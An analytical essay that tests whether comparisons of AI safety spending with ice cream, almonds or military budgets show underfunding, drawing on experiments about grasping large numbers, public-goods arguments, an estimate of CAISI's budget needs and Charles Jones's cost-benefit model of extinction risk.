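1. The world spends very little on preventing a certain catastrophe.
2. That catastrophe would be among the worst things that could happen.
3. So the world should spend more on preventing it.

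The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two steps. A gamma-ray burst from a nearby star could in principle kill most life on Earth, and governments spend almost nothing on preventing one. That doesn't show they should spend more, because no known technology could stop it. The argument also needs the premise that more spending would reduce the risk enough to be worth the cost. The popular comparisons contain no evidence for this, since they measure current spending and not what additional spending would achieve.

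### The case for making the comparison anyway

Economists have reason to expect underspending on safety before they look at any budget. A company that delays a new model for six months of testing pays the whole cost of the delay, while nearly all the benefit goes to people who own no shares in it. Jones, an economist at Stanford, writes that AI laboratories' actions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people who have no say in them, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls the slow progress of AI assurance (checking that systems behave as they should) a market failure that philanthropy is too limited to fix. On this view, readers should expect a small safety total, and the comparison only confirms that expectation.

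The small total also partly supports the missing premise. Funders usually pay for the most promising projects first, so returns tend to fall as a field grows, and a very small field probably still has good projects that lack funding. Spending on ice cream is about 70 times spending on AI safety, a gap wide enough to show that the field is small even with rough data.

Defenders can add that ice cream makes an unfamiliar sum easy to grasp. Researchers have tested that idea, though not with spending on safety.

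### Experiments on grasping large numbers

*Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016) tested short sentences that put a figure in perspective. The Marketing Society's *The power of context* gives examples from the project: 300 million firearms is about one for every person in the United States, and 400 feet is about the height of a 40-storey building. In three randomised online experiments with more than 3,200 participants, such sentences made people substantially better at recalling figures they had read, estimating figures they hadn't read, and noticing figures the researchers had altered. *To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) reported further experiments with over 1,000 people and found benefits that lasted six weeks.

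Readers seem to need help understanding large sums. In an experiment described in *Too Big to Comprehend?* (2019), people's support for government spending didn't depend on whether the cost was $718 million or $718 billion until the researchers changed how they presented the cost.

Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues looked for the reason in four experiments with about 400 people each (*Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, 2022). In two of them, showing costs per person instead of national totals produced modest gains. In one, participants saw the costs of eight government programmes under time pressure and then ranked them from memory. Those who saw national totals put an average of 17.9 of the 28 possible pairs in the right order, compared with 19.2 for those who saw costs per person. In the other, participants chose which of two programmes to fund, and the share choosing the cheaper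 one rose from 63 to 69 percent when they saw costs per person.

The same researchers also tested a unit nobody could have known, the "capitol dome", worth $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol. It helped about as much as costs per person did, so the benefit seems to come from making the numbers smaller, whether or not the unit is familiar. This is a problem for the ice cream comparison, which relies on familiarity and usually contains no number.

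In *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) asked people to act as newspaper editors and choose among three ways of explaining a dollar amount. For $100 million in a story about military cuts, the options were 30 cents for each American, the price of a high-end private jet, or about 0.01 percent of the military budget. Across many stories, familiar objects like the jet did worst, while costs per person did about as well as comparisons drawn from the story's subject. A comparison with a McDonald's restaurant is much more like the jet than like either of the other options. The middle estimate of $2.7 billion committed to AI safety in 2026 is about 33 cents for each person alive.

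These experiments all tested whether people understood how large a number was or could use it to compare costs, not whether they could tell if a budget was adequate. A vivid comparison might even make that harder to judge. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang et al., 2024) suggests that people are more sensitive to differences expressed in numbers and don't dwell on what a number leaves out. A spending comparison gives numbers for two budgets but not for how effective the spending is.

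### Private purchases and shared problems

Ice cream spending is also an odd comparison for a public task, because it is the sum of billions of small purchases, each of which gives the buyer something to eat. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explored the same contrast in *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds* (2019). He put spending on the 2018 American elections at about $5 billion, lobbying at $3.5 billion and think tanks at perhaps $500 million. Even with activist groups added, his total was $2 billion less than the $12 billion a year that the American almond industry earned.

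(The almond figure has a scope problem of its own. In a sequel, *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* (2025), Alexander describes the $12 billion as what Americans spent on almonds. American growers export most of their crop, so Americans themselves may well have spent less on almonds than on the election.)

Alexander argues that Americans can spend more on almonds than on elections without caring more about almonds than about who governs them, because $2 spent on almonds buys $2 worth of almonds, while $2 given to a candidate achieves nothing unless millions of other people also give. He estimated that Bernie Sanders's supporters, many of whom cared intensely about the result, had given about $2 each. The objection to the ice cream claim is therefore that a low total is weak evidence of what people value. Ice cream spending also comes to only about $8 per person a year worldwide, which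 hardly seems excessive.

Readers may not make that adjustment. Bogard, West and Fox (2026), in *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, found that people give too little weight to the size of groups when they compare totals. In one of their nine experiments, 56 percent of participants supported redistributing wealth when they saw each group's total, and more than 70 percent did when they saw the same data as averages. The study was about wealth, but someone comparing spending on ice cream with spending on AI safety may similarly forget how many people buy ice cream.

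A defender can reply that Alexander has explained why underspending happens. If everyone would gladly pay a few dollars for protection, but nobody does because one contribution makes no difference, then the total is too low by people's own standards. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the money would achieve something if everybody paid.

Alexander also considers a less hopeful explanation, from the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere, that companies spend little on elections because the money buys little influence. One of his readers similarly suggested that politicians may have little to offer that is worth buying. The coordination theory has trouble explaining Exxon Mobil, which is large enough to act alone. Alexander gives its revenue as $280 billion a year and its reported political spending as about $1 million per election cycle. Both theories predict low spending, so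 the total can't show which is right.

The sequel describes what happened when Fairshake, a political fund backed by the cryptocurrency industry, did spend more. It raised $260 million in 2024, compared with $20 million for a leading property industry group. Alexander thinks it worked, and reports that 85 percent of the candidates it backed won their primaries. But part of its strategy was to support incumbents who were going to win anyway, so that percentage is weak evidence. The episode does show how easily one or two rich donors can transform a small field such as AI safety, which gets more than half of its private grants from one funder.

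### Cheap tasks, scarce people and rival causes

Some important work doesn't cost much. An office that organises meetings and collects reports could be fully funded on a tiny budget, so a small budget alone isn't evidence of neglect. The best way to tell whether an office has too little money is to estimate what its work would cost. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, did this for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing and tracking advanced AI. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, and IFP estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to do the work the government has assigned to it. That shortfall of at least $69 million is much more useful to a legislator than a comparison with a restaurant. IFP wants CAISI to have more money, so its estimate deserves scrutiny, but critics can go through the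 tasks and dispute the cost of each one.

A field also can't use more money if it can't find people to hire. Alexander suspects that think tanks may lack talent more than money, and the same could be true of AI safety. Even 10,000 safety workers, about nine times the 2025 count, couldn't sensibly spend 1 percent of American GDP in a year, because that $290 billion would come to $29 million each. But money can enlarge the field by paying for training, salaries and computing power, and the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. A shortage of people is therefore a good reason to increase budgets gradually rather than leave them where they are.

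The hardest objection to answer is that other causes might save more lives for the same money. Suppose a health charity saves one life for every $5,000. With $1 billion it would save 200,000 people. For AI safety to save as many on average, counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the same billion would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by:

200,000 ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 40,000

Defenders often reply that extinction would also prevent all future generations, which could make a much smaller reduction in risk worthwhile. That depends on how much those possible lives should count, and people disagree deeply about it. Another reply is that the money could come from luxuries like ice cream instead of malaria nets. That's right in principle, but nobody is proposing to divert spending on ice cream. Coefficient Giving also gives roughly half its money to global health, so its next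 dollar for AI safety is much more likely to come from a health charity than from spending on luxuries.

### Military spending as a benchmark

A comparison between two kinds of protection avoids some of these problems. The "Statement on AI Inconsistency", a draft open letter that its author hoped experts would sign, asks why the United States spends $800 billion a year on its military but less than $0.1 billion on AI alignment and safety, a ratio of more than 8,000 to 1. Both sums are public money supposed to protect the same population from disaster, so nobody can dismiss the larger one as private spending on treats.

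The letter also tries to turn the ratio into a probability. It cites forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, with a median of 2.1 percent among people with strong forecasting records and 5 to 12 percent among AI experts. The author argues that anyone who thinks the present budgets are right must be 99.999 percent sure that no such catastrophe will happen. That leaves a risk of 0.001 percent, which is 8 percent divided by 8,000. The calculation therefore seems to assume that $800 billion is the right amount to spend on protection against an 8 percent risk, and that spending on every other risk should be proportional to its size.

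A budget should depend on how much risk each additional dollar removes. Two equally dangerous threats can warrant very different budgets if countering one takes ships, fuel and a million soldiers and countering the other takes a few thousand researchers with computers. Military power also depends partly on exceeding a rival's, so one country's spending pushes up another's. A published safety technique, by contrast, can protect people everywhere without each country paying to discover it again.

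One objection is that American forces also defend countries far more likely to be invaded. The author replies that this can't be the main reason for the military budget, because the United States spends only about $100 billion a year on foreign aid, and concludes that the real reason for the gap is habit. This may well be true, but if habit set the military budget, then $800 billion isn't a reliable guide to what protection is worth, and the inconsistency could be as much a reason to cut that budget as to raise the other.

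The comparison is still somewhat useful as a question to legislators. CAISI's $15 million is about 1/53,000 of the military figure, and it would be surprising if that were the best allocation of public money. But showing that the gap is a mistake requires an estimate of what more safety spending would accomplish.

### Charles Jones's attempt to supply the missing premise

Jones tries to work out how much it would be worth spending on AI risk from the value that American agencies already place on safety. When they decide whether a safer road or cleaner air justifies its cost, they value an average life at about $10 million. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is then worth, for each person:

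1% × $10 million = $100,000

This is more than the country's GDP per person, which is about $85,000 a year. But the payment protects the rest of a person's life, so Jones spreads it over time. He suggests that spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate if the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years. He counts only people alive now, so the estimate doesn't depend on how much weight future generations should get.

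The $100,000 is what people should be willing to pay to remove the whole risk. Jones then has to assume how much of that risk spending can remove. His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over about a decade, and that spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of this removable risk, and each further year's GDP would remove half of what was left of it. He varies these assumptions widely.

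On the baseline assumptions, his model gives an optimal budget of 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average optimal budget was 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the simulations and exactly zero in 33.1 percent. Fewer than 2 percent fell in between, so the model's optimal budget is nearly always either zero or far more than anyone now spends. It tends to be zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Making spending a fifth as effective as in the baseline is enough to bring the optimal budget to zero.

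In the model, people divide their income between ordinary consumption and protection, so the answer is a share of GDP. A life is valued at about 180 years of consumption, and the effectiveness of spending is the share of risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. The model doesn't include laboratories, researchers or tests, so it can indicate how much a country should be willing to spend, but not what to buy or whether enough useful projects exist.

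The baseline result is also hard to reconcile with the $100,000 sum. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth about $33,000 to each person, or about a quarter of the cost.

The March 2025 version of the paper appears to measure the value of life in years of income but the cost of protection in ten-year periods, which makes protection look about ten times too cheap. Measuring both in years changes the baseline answer. The first dollars do the most good, and the model has them removing risk at a rate of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the removable half percent for each year's GDP spent. So each of those dollars would return:

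(0.69 × 0.5% × $10 million) ÷ $85,000 ≈ $0.41

If the first dollars spent on safety returned only 41 cents each, the best budget would be zero. But this result depends heavily on the assumptions, so it doesn't prove that safety spending is wasteful. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the first dollars would return about $2 each. If the risk stayed at 1 percent but future people were given the modest weight that Jones tries in one scenario, the return would triple to about $1.20.

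The same method can test a more realistic budget increase. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 3.4 million. That is a far easier test than matching the health charity. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first billion would reduce the risk by only about 1 in 8 million, but those assumptions describe spending on the scale of a whole economy. The next billion in a field this small could do much better or achieve nothing, depending on which projects it funded. Researchers can measure whether a training method makes a model less likely to deceive its users, but they still have to guess how much that changes the chance of extinction.
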